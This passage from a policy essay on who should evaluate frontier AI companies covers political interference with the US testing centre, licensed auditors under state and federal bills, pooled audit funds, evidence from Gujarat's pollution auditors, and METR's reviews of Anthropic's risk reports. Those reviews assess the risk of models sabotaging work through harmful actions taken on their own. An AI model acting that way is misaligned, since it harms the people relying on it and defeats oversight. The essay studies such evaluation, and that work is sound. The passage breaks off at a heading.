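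The first answer applies less clearly to the US centre, whose mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations. The classified test would presumably fall to the defence or intelligence agencies it coordinates with. The centre is already working on the second kind of test, and NIST is taking comments until February 22, 2027 on its draft guidance for measuring how much help AI gives people.

The memo's criteria also work for deciding who should review a company's whistleblowing policy, although the memo doesn't cover reviews of companies. Reviewers need to know employment law and how staff report problems, as many lawyers and academics do. The work costs little and requires no classified information or access to a model. The company itself is the worst candidate because it would be judging how it treats its own critics. A small outside team can therefore review the written policy, as the Future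 of Life Institute's panel already does.

Finding out whether the policy works is much harder. Reviewers would need to see past complaints and speak to staff in private, and a company with something to hide would refuse. The memo's question about access therefore still matters, but it concerns access to records and people. A public body that can demand documents has a clear advantage. The European AI Office comes closest to having the access reviewers need, because it can demand documents and also receive confidential reports from people who work with AI companies, through a tool described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). But it could demand complaint records only if they bear on a duty under the AI Act, and many ordinary workplace complaints would not.

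### The remaking of the US institute

The strongest objection to relying on governments is what happened to the American institute, but its 2025 renaming seems to have changed little. The institute kept its $10 million, and FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found its main role more or less unchanged. "Safety" did disappear from the name, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

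The more serious interference came in 2026:

- In April, the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days.
- In May, the Commerce Department took down a description of the centre's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft.
- In June, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.
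- In July, the centre lost Burns's successor, Chris Fall, who had lasted three months (MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports his departure).
- In November, two former officials told Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office.

The centre's test results also had little influence on the Commerce Department's decision to block Mythos and Fable with export controls, Transformer reports. The centre seems to have tested one of Anthropic's new models days before the block, but the decision came out of a struggle among the president's advisers and several business leaders.

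The centre had public money and no clients who could pay for a favourable result, but the government still stopped it from publishing. By the standard of Adan and colleagues, an evaluator that needs its funder's permission to publish isn't independent, even if the funder is a government. The ban may also have been selective. NIST still lists the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, and a government trying to sell American AI abroad has an interest in publishing the flaws of Chinese models.

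One of the main arguments for public institutes is that they can handle secrets, but this ability can also make this worse. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Defenders reply that the centre needs a better law. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill that would make the centre permanent and give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. OpenAI has lobbied for the centre, and City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), from a free-market think tank, argues that the centre has the right focus but too little capacity. Other proposals would move it out of NIST or have it license private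 auditors.

A permanent centre would be harder to close, but the White House could still dislike its director, and officials could still tell it not to publish. A law requiring it to publish would address the 2026 problem more directly. Some people think reporting to the White House could bring the centre prominence and money. That is possible, but it would also make the centre more dependent on whoever is president.

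Britain offers a more hopeful example, since its government has planned its institute's budget years ahead and then added to it in October. But the same package included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, which OpenAI and Anthropic will support with up to £200 million in model credits. Although the lab is separate from the institute, the government runs both, so it now has a reason to stay on good terms with two of the companies it tests.

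The Oxford memo warned that cuts in public spending could turn government institutes into a "single point of failure" and recommended a range of outside evaluators with different funders. The American case shows that a single institute can also fail even if its budget isn't cut.

### Pay and voluntary access

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told a House hearing in July that the centre struggles to recruit because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. His solution was to bring in talented people for "tours of duty". METR offers high salaries and is still short of suitable people, so governments would probably have trouble hiring even if they paid much more.

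Governments still attract good people. The US centre's head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, and Transformer says the centre is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington. But an official who expects to join a frontier developer in two years has a reason not to offend one, even if the institute itself has no clients.

The UK and US institutes, like METR, depend on companies' consent. A company that shut out the US centre might have to deal with less expert and less friendly officials instead, since the Trump administration has blocked Anthropic's models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 without giving the centre any legal power. This may be one reason OpenAI defends the centre. Companies were still cooperating with the British institute in October 2026, when WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*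 (2026) reported that it was testing the newest models after working with developers and the US government.

Companies will cooperate voluntarily like this only as long as they fear something worse. The EU's legal right to evaluate models is a firmer basis, but the AI Office has had that right only since August and has far fewer specialists than the UK institute.

### Testing models and judging companies

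The UK and US institutes mostly test models and seldom judge how a company manages risk. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn asked the Associated Press what role government testing plays if companies are also setting up internal evaluation and hiring outside evaluators. One answer is that the institutes should concentrate on what others can't do, such as tests that need classified information. A government that ranked companies would face heavy lobbying from those near the bottom.

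The European AI Office has the best legal tools for judging companies, because it tests what their models can do and also enforces duties on how they handle serious risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the EU's code of practice, while Meta has not. According to Christoph, the Commission has said it will place more trust in signatories and ask non-signatories for more information. That is a reasonable way to ration a small staff, but it means the office will look less closely at companies that have promised to follow the code, even though the main purpose of evaluating them would be to check whether they do.

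## The case for licensed auditors and a shared fund

Another proposal is for governments to require audits of AI companies and license private auditors to do them. Companies rather than taxpayers would pay, and a separate body would assign the auditors so that no company could choose a lenient one. A hostile government could still interfere with the licensing body, but it couldn't silence every evaluator with one instruction, the way the White House silenced the US centre's publications.

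Kalkar and colleagues argue that AI companies should pay because they profit from the products that create the risk, and because they know more about that risk than anyone else but may still spend too little on understanding it. They argue against letting companies choose the auditor by pointing to credit ratings, where the party being assessed normally chooses and pays its assessor, an arrangement called issuer-pays. Before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that didn't get a top rating from one agency could go to another.

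The private auditors in this plan are called independent verification organisations (IVOs). Andrew Freedman's non-profit, Fathom, has promoted the idea most. In Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, an IVO checks one version of an AI system for stated uses, and its findings don't apply to a new version or a different use. A company that uses one model both to draft emails and to screen job applicants might need an IVO only for the screening. The IVO's findings are evidence for regulators, courts and insurers, who decide what to do about them.

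### Where the idea is law

Lawmakers have been much keener on licensing auditors than on sharing out the bill. None of these laws, bills and codes creates a fund to pay auditors:

| Measure | Is evaluation compulsory? | Who licenses evaluators? | Who pays? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 (law) | No | Government Operations Agency | The company, if it hires an IVO |
| California AB 1405 (law) | No | The same agency, through a registry from 2029 | The company; auditors pay a registration fee |
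| Connecticut HB 5222 (law) | No, a pilot for volunteers | Department of Consumer Protection | Presumably the company |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Yes, every year from 2028 for large developers | Nobody | The company |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, for large and very large developers | Commerce Department, for the IVOs that assess very large developers | The company |
| EU code of practice | Yes, in certain situations, for companies that sign | Nobody | The company |

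California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how auditors can apply to become independent verification organizations (IVOs), who qualifies and how an IVO can lose its status. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), expressly does not require any developer to hire an IVO. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results.

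Earlier drafts were stronger. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill originally had the state's attorney general appoint private certifiers for three-year terms. If someone sued a developer over harm from a certified model, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. This would have given developers equally strong reasons to get certified and to find a lenient certifier. A later draft dropped the presumption and proposed a state commission on AI safety, which the legislature then dropped too. Under the final law, an audit is relevant in a lawsuit but doesn't settle it.

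AB 1405 creates a registry for auditors. From January 1, 2029, nobody may offer or conduct the audits it covers without registering, and the public will be able to report an auditor's misconduct. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that legislators weakened this bill as well. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law bans auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only during the audit. It also has a general rule against relationships that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.

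In May 2026, Connecticut's legislature passed a pilot that lets the state approve up to five IVOs to check AI systems against the state's risk standards. A company that passes gets some help with its evidence if someone sues it, a weaker version of the incentive that California removed.

Illinois is the only state that requires audits of AI developers. California and New York already required large developers to publish safety information (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Illinois rule applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The developer hires the auditor, who must be competent and financially independent of it but doesn't need a licence. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with fines of up to $1 million for a first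 violation and $3 million for later ones. Those fines are very small for companies of this size, so the embarrassment of a bad audit is probably the stronger deterrent.

The EU's code of practice works differently because companies choose whether to sign it. According to Tech Policy Press, the code lists the situations in which signatories need an independent assessment. Signatories find their own evaluators.

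### The FRONTIER Act

The federal bill comes closest to making IVOs compulsory. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who also sponsored the bill to make the US testing centre permanent, introduced it on July 23, 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and four others. The text of the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the tier below:

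- A frontier developer trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It has to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about serious safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years. It has to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it follows the framework.
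- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. It has to retain an IVO licensed by the Commerce Department.

The top tier contains about five companies, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on an online forum.

The yearly auditor checks whether a company does what it promised, and the IVO also judges whether the promises are good enough. A company with a lax framework could easily pass the yearly audit. The audit is still useful because it would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, a subject Zvi Mowshowitz found missing from all four of OpenAI's agreements with evaluators.

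An IVO's assessment would go as follows:

1. The company gives the IVO access to unredacted records, systems and staff, including those concerned with models it uses only internally.
2. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the company and to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security at the same time.
3. The company has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems.
4. The IVO has seven days after that to give a signed opinion on whether the fixes are adequate.
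5. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy. Officials who think it has redacted too much can ask the under secretary to review the redactions.

If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can suspend the model's development or use. A company that breaks these rules faces fines of up to $1 million per violation per day.

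These terms are much better for evaluators than any they have negotiated. Apollo's contract with OpenAI restricts which staff Apollo can approach and which models it can examine, while an IVO could ask for any information it reasonably needed. The duty to cover internal use also matters, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

But very large developers would still choose their own IVO and pay it. The bill bans payment tied to results for the yearly audits and leaves the IVOs' conflict-of-interest rules to the Commerce Department. Its main protection against a lenient IVO is that the IVO loses its licence if a model it has approved turns out to carry unacceptable risk, unless it had already reported the problem and the company failed to act on its advice. That is a serious threat to a firm whose whole business is auditing, but officials might discover the mistake only after something had gone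 badly wrong. The under secretary can also order an extra assessment to check an IVO's findings, which seems the more useful safeguard because it can happen before an accident.

IVOs would be immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving the models they assessed, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by their wilful misconduct. Without some protection, few small non-profits would dare to audit a company whose mistakes could cost billions of dollars. But immunity would leave careless auditors with little to fear from the courts, so the government would have to police carelessness.

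### AVERI's levels of assurance

A licence shows that an auditor is qualified, but an audit can still be anything from a brief document review to a long investigation. In a paper led by AVERI, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

AAL-1 matches the best evaluation practices of late 2025. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At AAL-2 they see more confidential material, take less on trust and look at risks across the whole company. METR's work inside Anthropic, which began after the paper came out, is probably closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2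 soon for the most advanced developers. They say AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible and call for research to make them so.

The levels would be useful even without a law, because companies now use the same words for very different arrangements. A reader who sees "AAL-1" would know that the auditor had to rely mostly on the company's word.

The paper also proposes three protections for auditors' independence. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and cooling-off periods would apply to people moving between auditors and AI companies in either direction. California's experience with AB 1405 suggests that this last rule will be hard to pass. Brundage and colleagues also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation and whose standards the government would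 approve.

They call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, but their main recommendations don't include a particular model. They expect insurers and government purchasing rules to encourage companies to accept audits. AVERI now supports legally requiring audits of all frontier developers, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

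The paper's many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and SaferAI, all of which could get work from such a requirement, and staff of Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company. The parts of the proposal that create demand for audits therefore deserve close scrutiny. The independence rules are easier to trust because they would mostly constrain the authors' own employers.

### Two designs for a shared fund

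Under the 2025 plan in Tech Policy Press, each leading company might give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to an AI Assessment Fund. The biggest companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million a year, about what a large American company pays its financial auditor. The fund would grow automatically with the industry.

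An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. It would move assessors to a different company after a set period so that they don't become too close to one developer, and give them a protected way to report interference.

The plan's weakness is that companies would join voluntarily. Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would bring the founding members together and provide the first money. That could happen quickly because it doesn't need a law. But a company that disliked an assessment could leave, and the fund would struggle to be strict with companies whose contributions it needed the following year.

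Kalkar and colleagues (November 2026) would make payment compulsory. An oversight body, which might or might not be part of the government, would decide which organisations qualify as IVOs and check the quality of their work. A fund administrator inside the oversight body, but with separate governance, would collect the fees, assign IVOs to companies and pay the IVOs. Neither companies nor IVOs would have any say in running it.

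The administrator would invite IVOs to bid for each assessment by submitting a plan of what they would test and how. It would reject bids that weren't technically good enough and compare prices only among the rest. If several IVOs qualified, it could rotate the work between them. The company could object to the chosen IVO by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't pick a replacement.

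The fund would pay an IVO in stages, for example when it finished collecting data and when it delivered its final assessment. The fund's administrator wouldn't see the findings, so it would be hard for them to reward favorable ones. IVOs also wouldn't earn more for finding more failures. A company couldn't pass by withholding information, because the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

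The fund would have five budget accounts:

- core verification, which pays for the assessments
- a protected reserve for repeating tests, responding to incidents and retesting after a company has fixed a problem
- shared methods and new entrants, which gives grants for training, reusable tests and proficiency exams
- public reporting of findings combined across many assessments
- administration and oversight

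The protected reserve is probably the best idea in the design, because neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block a repeat test. Under a voluntary agreement, an evaluator has to ask the company for access again. The grants for new entrants also matter, because a fund that paid only for assessments would tend to keep hiring the same few groups.

### Where the designs borrow from

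Kalkar and colleagues take parts of the design from existing bodies, but none of these does everything the fund would have to do.

Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after Enron's collapse, to supervise the firms that audit American public companies. Public companies and broker-dealers must pay it an annual "accounting support fee" and face legal action if they don't. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial markets regulator, oversees the board, including its fees. This is a good model for collecting money, because a company can't stop paying when it dislikes a decision. But the fee pays for supervising auditors. Each public company still hires and pays its own auditor, so the PCAOB isn't evidence that a central body can assign auditors well.

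Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the review of their clinical trials by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether each drug can go on sale. The industry pays its examiner without choosing it, but the examiner is a government agency, and the companies run the trials themselves. An AI version would look more like charging developers for a government institute's work than like an IVO market.

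Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users may post, gets its money from a trust. Meta put in $130 million for the first six years and can't take it back. The trust, rather than Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and trustees have to agree before a member's contract ends early. That protects members well while the money lasts, but only Meta can refill the trust. A fund with several contributors would be safer, but if contributions were voluntary, they could all stop at the same time.

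The Health Effects Institute studies the health effects of air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the world's motor vehicle industry. One committee oversees the research and another reviews it, and both are independent of the sponsors and of each other. This is the closest match for deciding who evaluates AI companies, since the industry helps pay for research that could hurt it but doesn't control the results. However, the institute only does research and doesn't inspect its funders' factories.

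### Dividing a $100 million bill

Suppose a law requires three AI companies to pay a combined $100 million a year into a fund. Company A is large and releases few models. Company C is much smaller but releases new models often, so the fund's administrator orders more assessments of it.

| Company | Yearly revenue | Assessments in the year | Equal fee | Fee by revenue | Fee by number of assessments |
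|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 billion | 4 | $33.3 million | $60 million | $20 million |
| B | $30 billion | 6 | $33.3 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| C | $10 billion | 10 | $33.3 million | $10 million | $50 million |

Equal fees are simple and stop any company from becoming the fund's main customer. But Company C pays 0.33% of its revenue and Company A only 0.06%, and a fourth company with $1 billion in revenue would pay 2.5%.

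When fees are based on revenue, every company pays the same 0.1%, but Company A supplies 60% of the money. If A threatened to move abroad or fought the fee in court, the administrator would have a good reason to treat it gently. A large reserve and a rule setting fees years in advance would help.

Charging by the number of assessments matches each company's bill to the work it causes. But Company C pays half the total, which is 0.5% of its revenue, a rate 15 times Company A's. Each extra assessment also costs a company $5 million, so it has a reason to lobby for fewer of them or to label a new model as a minor update.

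A mixture of fees based on revenue and fees based on assessments is probably best. If each supplied half the money, A would pay $40 million and B and C $30 million each. No company would supply most of the money, and the cost of an extra assessment would fall to $2.5 million. Kalkar and colleagues suggest a similar mix, with fees that reflect the expected workload and a sliding scale for companies of different sizes.

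The total is realistic, since three companies paying under the AI Assessment Fund's formula would have contributed between $30 million and $150 million. If 70% went to core verification, each of the 20 assessments would get $3.5 million, enough to pay seven people for a year at AVERI's planned cost per employee. The assessments would need 140 qualified people in all, and hiring them would be harder than raising the money.

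### Slow laws

Even a quick law would take years to produce an audit. If the FRONTIER Act took effect on January 1, 2027, the Commerce Department would have until the end of June to write its licensing rules. Very large developers would then have up to a year after the department licensed the first available IVO to hire one, and the first report could come six months after that. The first compulsory report might therefore not arrive until the end of 2028. Kalkar and colleagues cite a figure that leading companies each release a model about every two months, so each might release a dozen before then.

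Congress is unlikely to be that quick. The bill went to committee the day Obernolte introduced it. In late November he said House Republicans hoped to pass an AI bill from the summer, which he had co-written, before the new Congress meets on January 3, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). After that, Democrats will control both chambers, and Trump opposes most restrictions on the industry. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects both parties to support rules for frontier models but calls the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

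The FRONTIER Act could also slow progress by overriding state laws on auditing, as BillTrack50 notes. If it passed in its present form, it might displace Illinois's audits before the first one took place. At a panel in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, objected to the bill's three-year limit on state action, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The industry responds that companies need one national standard, and fifty different audit regimes would indeed waste the time of a small pool of auditors.

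States can pass laws quickly when they want to. Illinois's bill had been stuck for a year when legislators revived it in May 2026. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the Senate passed it 52 to 5 on May 21 and the House passed it 110 to 0 six days later. But companies still got until 2028 to prepare for the audits.

### Standards that don't exist yet

An accountant can compare a company's books with detailed accounting rules. Kalkar and colleagues found that AI auditors have no equivalent rules, and that nobody has yet set up bodies to certify evaluators or validate their methods. The FRONTIER Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing approaches" in their yearly audits, but these hardly exist for frontier AI.

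The bill also requires IVOs to judge whether a company has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which it defines as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh that risk. No test can measure this. An IVO would have to weigh the value of, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and two honest IVOs could easily disagree. Kalkar and colleagues think elected lawmakers should decide which risks need intervention and IVOs should only check for them. I agree, and I think the bill leaves too much of the political decision to IVOs.

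Requiring audits too early could turn them into a box-ticking routine, and a company with a clean audit would look safer than it is. Kalkar and colleagues would start by licensing auditors on what officials can already check, such as their expertise, procedures and conflicts of interest, and would require particular tests only as researchers validated them. That is sensible, but early audits would then be better evidence of whether companies keep their promises than of whether their models are safe.

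### Who controls the licences

A company that can't choose its auditor may try to influence whoever does. In California, the working groups that help set the standards for IVOs must include engineers from competing AI companies, along with safety experts. Including the engineers is reasonable because they understand the technology, but they will also know which standards their employers can meet most easily. Would-be auditors have influence too. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the source of the bill.

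Politicians may be a bigger threat to independent audits than companies are. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary would appoint the under secretary who licenses IVOs. The same department's testing centre had to stop publishing its assessments in June. The under secretary could raise, but not lower, the thresholds that decide which companies the law covers. An administration that disliked audits could exempt companies by raising the thresholds, or delay audits by taking a long time to license anyone, since the deadline for hiring an IVO runs from the first licence.

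Kalkar and colleagues suggest protecting the oversight body from political changes and government salary limits, perhaps by making it a non-profit. They cite ABET, the private American body that accredits engineering degrees. ABET has an easier job, though, because universities want accreditation to attract students, while a frontier developer has no similar reason to want a stricter auditor.

A fund administrator would also have a lot of power over IVOs. An IVO that now worries about offending OpenAI would worry about offending the administrator instead, and there would be only one administrator. Protections such as published rules, a committee with fixed terms and yearly public accounts would make abuse easier to notice. The administrator would still have one big advantage over a company as a funder, since it wouldn't lose money when an audit went badly for a developer.

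### Which harms count

The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that encouraged hundreds of users to harm themselves in separate conversations would probably fall outside that definition, as would software that unfairly rejected thousands of job applicants.

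Kalkar and colleagues argue that this focus directs audits toward developers' concerns and neglects those of the schools, employers and patients who use AI every day. AVERI's proposal is broader than the federal bill, covering deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour and information security as well as social harms such as addiction to AI.

One practical argument for the narrow focus is that only a few companies build models that could cause a catastrophe, so a small number of auditors could cover them. Doctors and employers also already have regulators. Widening the system would bring in far more companies. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91% of North American respondents said their organisations used AI in at least one part of the business. They would limit IVOs' work to the riskiest uses, based on how severe and reversible the harm is, how many people it affects and whether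 an existing regulator can already assess it. Connecticut's pilot, which will check AI systems against the state's own standards for risk and harm, should give an early indication of whether a wider system is manageable.

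## Does it matter who pays the evaluator?

People who work on AI evaluation disagree about what biases an evaluator's findings. Many critics blame the company's fee, because an evaluator who wants the next contract has a reason to please the client. Apollo Research and Epoch AI still accept company money, in effect betting that published norms, editorial control and the fear of losing their reputation will keep them honest. Others think the fee is only one kind of leverage. Kalkar and colleagues argue that the company controls the terms whether it pays an evaluator or invites one without paying. Bak-Coleman worries about donors who own part of the company being evaluated.

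If the fee is the problem, changing who pays should change what the same evaluators report about the same facts. Nobody has tried this with AI companies, but economists have tried something similar with factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required many of its more polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor.

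Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator. It covered all 473 plants that needed an audit from a private firm in two industrial regions. They picked 233 plants at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

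- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees. Plants under the old system reported paying about 24,000 on average.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, typically within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half got 52,500.

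The colleges also took readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. On average, these auditors reported pollution 0.30 standard deviations lower than the colleges found, and a suspicious number of their readings fell just below the legal limit. In 29% of cases, they reported a reading as legal when it wasn't.

Under the new system, that figure fell by 23 percentage points, to about 6%. Auditors' readings rose by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which closed 50% to 70% of the gap. About six months after the last audit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system, and the dirtiest plants had cut the most.

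In the second year, 15 of the 34 active audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues found that these firms reported more truthfully at the plants that hadn't chosen or paid them, so the improvement can't be explained only by the new system attracting more honest firms.

The Gujarat evidence suggests that professional rules alone are not enough, because auditors there already worked under many. Every audit team needed members with degrees in particular subjects and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off any auditor who filed a false report. But it considered the reports so unreliable that it mostly reviewed them as a formality, so the evidence counts mainly against rules that nobody enforces.

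Reputation didn't keep the auditors honest either, because their customers were the plants, and the most valuable reputation was one for leniency. Whether reputation keeps an AI evaluator honest probably also depends on who pays it. METR's donors pay for credible findings, while a consulting firm has to consider how its next client will view its last report.

### Which part of the reform worked

Each plant in the new system got all four changes at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing the payer. Duflo and colleagues have some non-randomised evidence that paying for accuracy in the second year helped by itself.

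The parts of the experiment probably depend on each other. If nobody repeated the measurements, a plant could pay its auditor a little extra on the side. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still help an auditor win business, even with occasional checks. An auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of the work has a reason to skip it. Before the experiment, auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, which was less than the cost of collecting and analysing the samples, and some auditors had evidently stopped taking them.

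The researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more per audit, which exceeded the 21,000-rupee rise in the average payment.

Supporters of a pooled fund for AI evaluation can therefore cite Gujarat only if their fund also includes the other parts of that reform. Kalkar and colleagues' design comes fairly close, since the fund would assign evaluators and set aside money for repeat tests. A fund that paid evaluators but let each company pick its own would copy just one part. The FRONTIER Act lets an official order a second assessment but leaves the largest developers to choose and pay their auditors. Duflo and colleagues expect checks to be a weak incentive under those conditions.

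### Bond ratings and accountants

A credit rating is a judgement about whether a borrower will repay, so it is closer to an opinion on a company's risk management than a pollution reading is. The big agencies used to sell their ratings to investors, but since the 1970s they have mostly charged the bond issuers. Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies of whether this matters.

Strobl and Xia (2011) compared the ratings that the same companies received from two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. A difference in ratings could reflect different methods, or undue pessimism at the investor-paid agency. But the difference was larger where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, which is much harder to explain without a conflict of interest. The study wasn't an experiment, though, and companies that bring an agency more business may also differ in other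 ways that affect their ratings.

Griffin and Tang (2011) studied a single agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans that became notorious in the 2008 financial crisis. The internal team that monitored ratings was more accurate than the business-oriented team that issued them, and the size of their disagreement predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same agency, so the source of its income can't explain the difference, which may come from how close each team was to the deal. An evaluator that takes company money could cheaply separate the staff who win contracts from the staff who write conclusions.

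Neither study tested a reform, and few reforms have gone far enough to study. In 2008, the rating agencies agreed with New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, that issuers would pay for ratings upfront. This presumably made it harder for issuers to withhold the fee when they disliked a rating, but they still chose the agency. After the Enron scandal, three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change accountants regularly, but the proposal didn't become law. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

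The research on accountants is more worrying for evaluators who refuse fees. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997) and Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore (2002) suggest that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. An accountant with this bias isn't lying, so the threat of punishment for lying won't do much to prevent it. Refusing the fee may not do much either if the involvement comes from months of working alongside people the evaluator likes and respects.

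The Gujarat experiment shows that changing incentives reduces at least some auditors' bias. But it provides much less evidence about whether changing incentives would reduce sincere mistakes. An auditor who reports a reading without taking a sample knows that the number is made up, while an accountant who accepts a client's optimistic estimate may believe it, as may an AI evaluator who accepts a developer's account of why a safeguard works.

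### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic regularly publishes reports arguing that the risks from its models are low. METR's *Updates* lists five METR reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026. METR took no payment, but it depended on Anthropic for documents and access.

The first two reviews covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes by itself. METR (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that this risk was "very low but not negligible" for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found its evidence "generally clearly represented".

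The third review, in May 2026, was much harsher. Anthropic had argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR wrote that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. It had several objections:

- Anthropic relied on an internal survey about how its staff used the model, which had too few respondents and too few answer options.
- METR's earlier research had found that people answer surveys like this inaccurately.
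- Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".
- The argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, partly because its own tests suggested that the model couldn't automate research in key fields, though it said it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR updated its review to match, but it recommended the original review to readers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic had also given it non-public material, including the company's internal review of the report.

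The November review covered the same subject with far better access. In its public August report, Anthropic had said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Working from Anthropic's private numbers, METR got 1.97, according to *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. Anthropic's statement was true, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to 2. The closeness matters because Anthropic has committed to stronger security and monitoring once AI makes two years of progress possible in one.

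METR judged that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. Soon afterwards, Anthropic said in a filing for its share sale that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

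### What Anthropic removed

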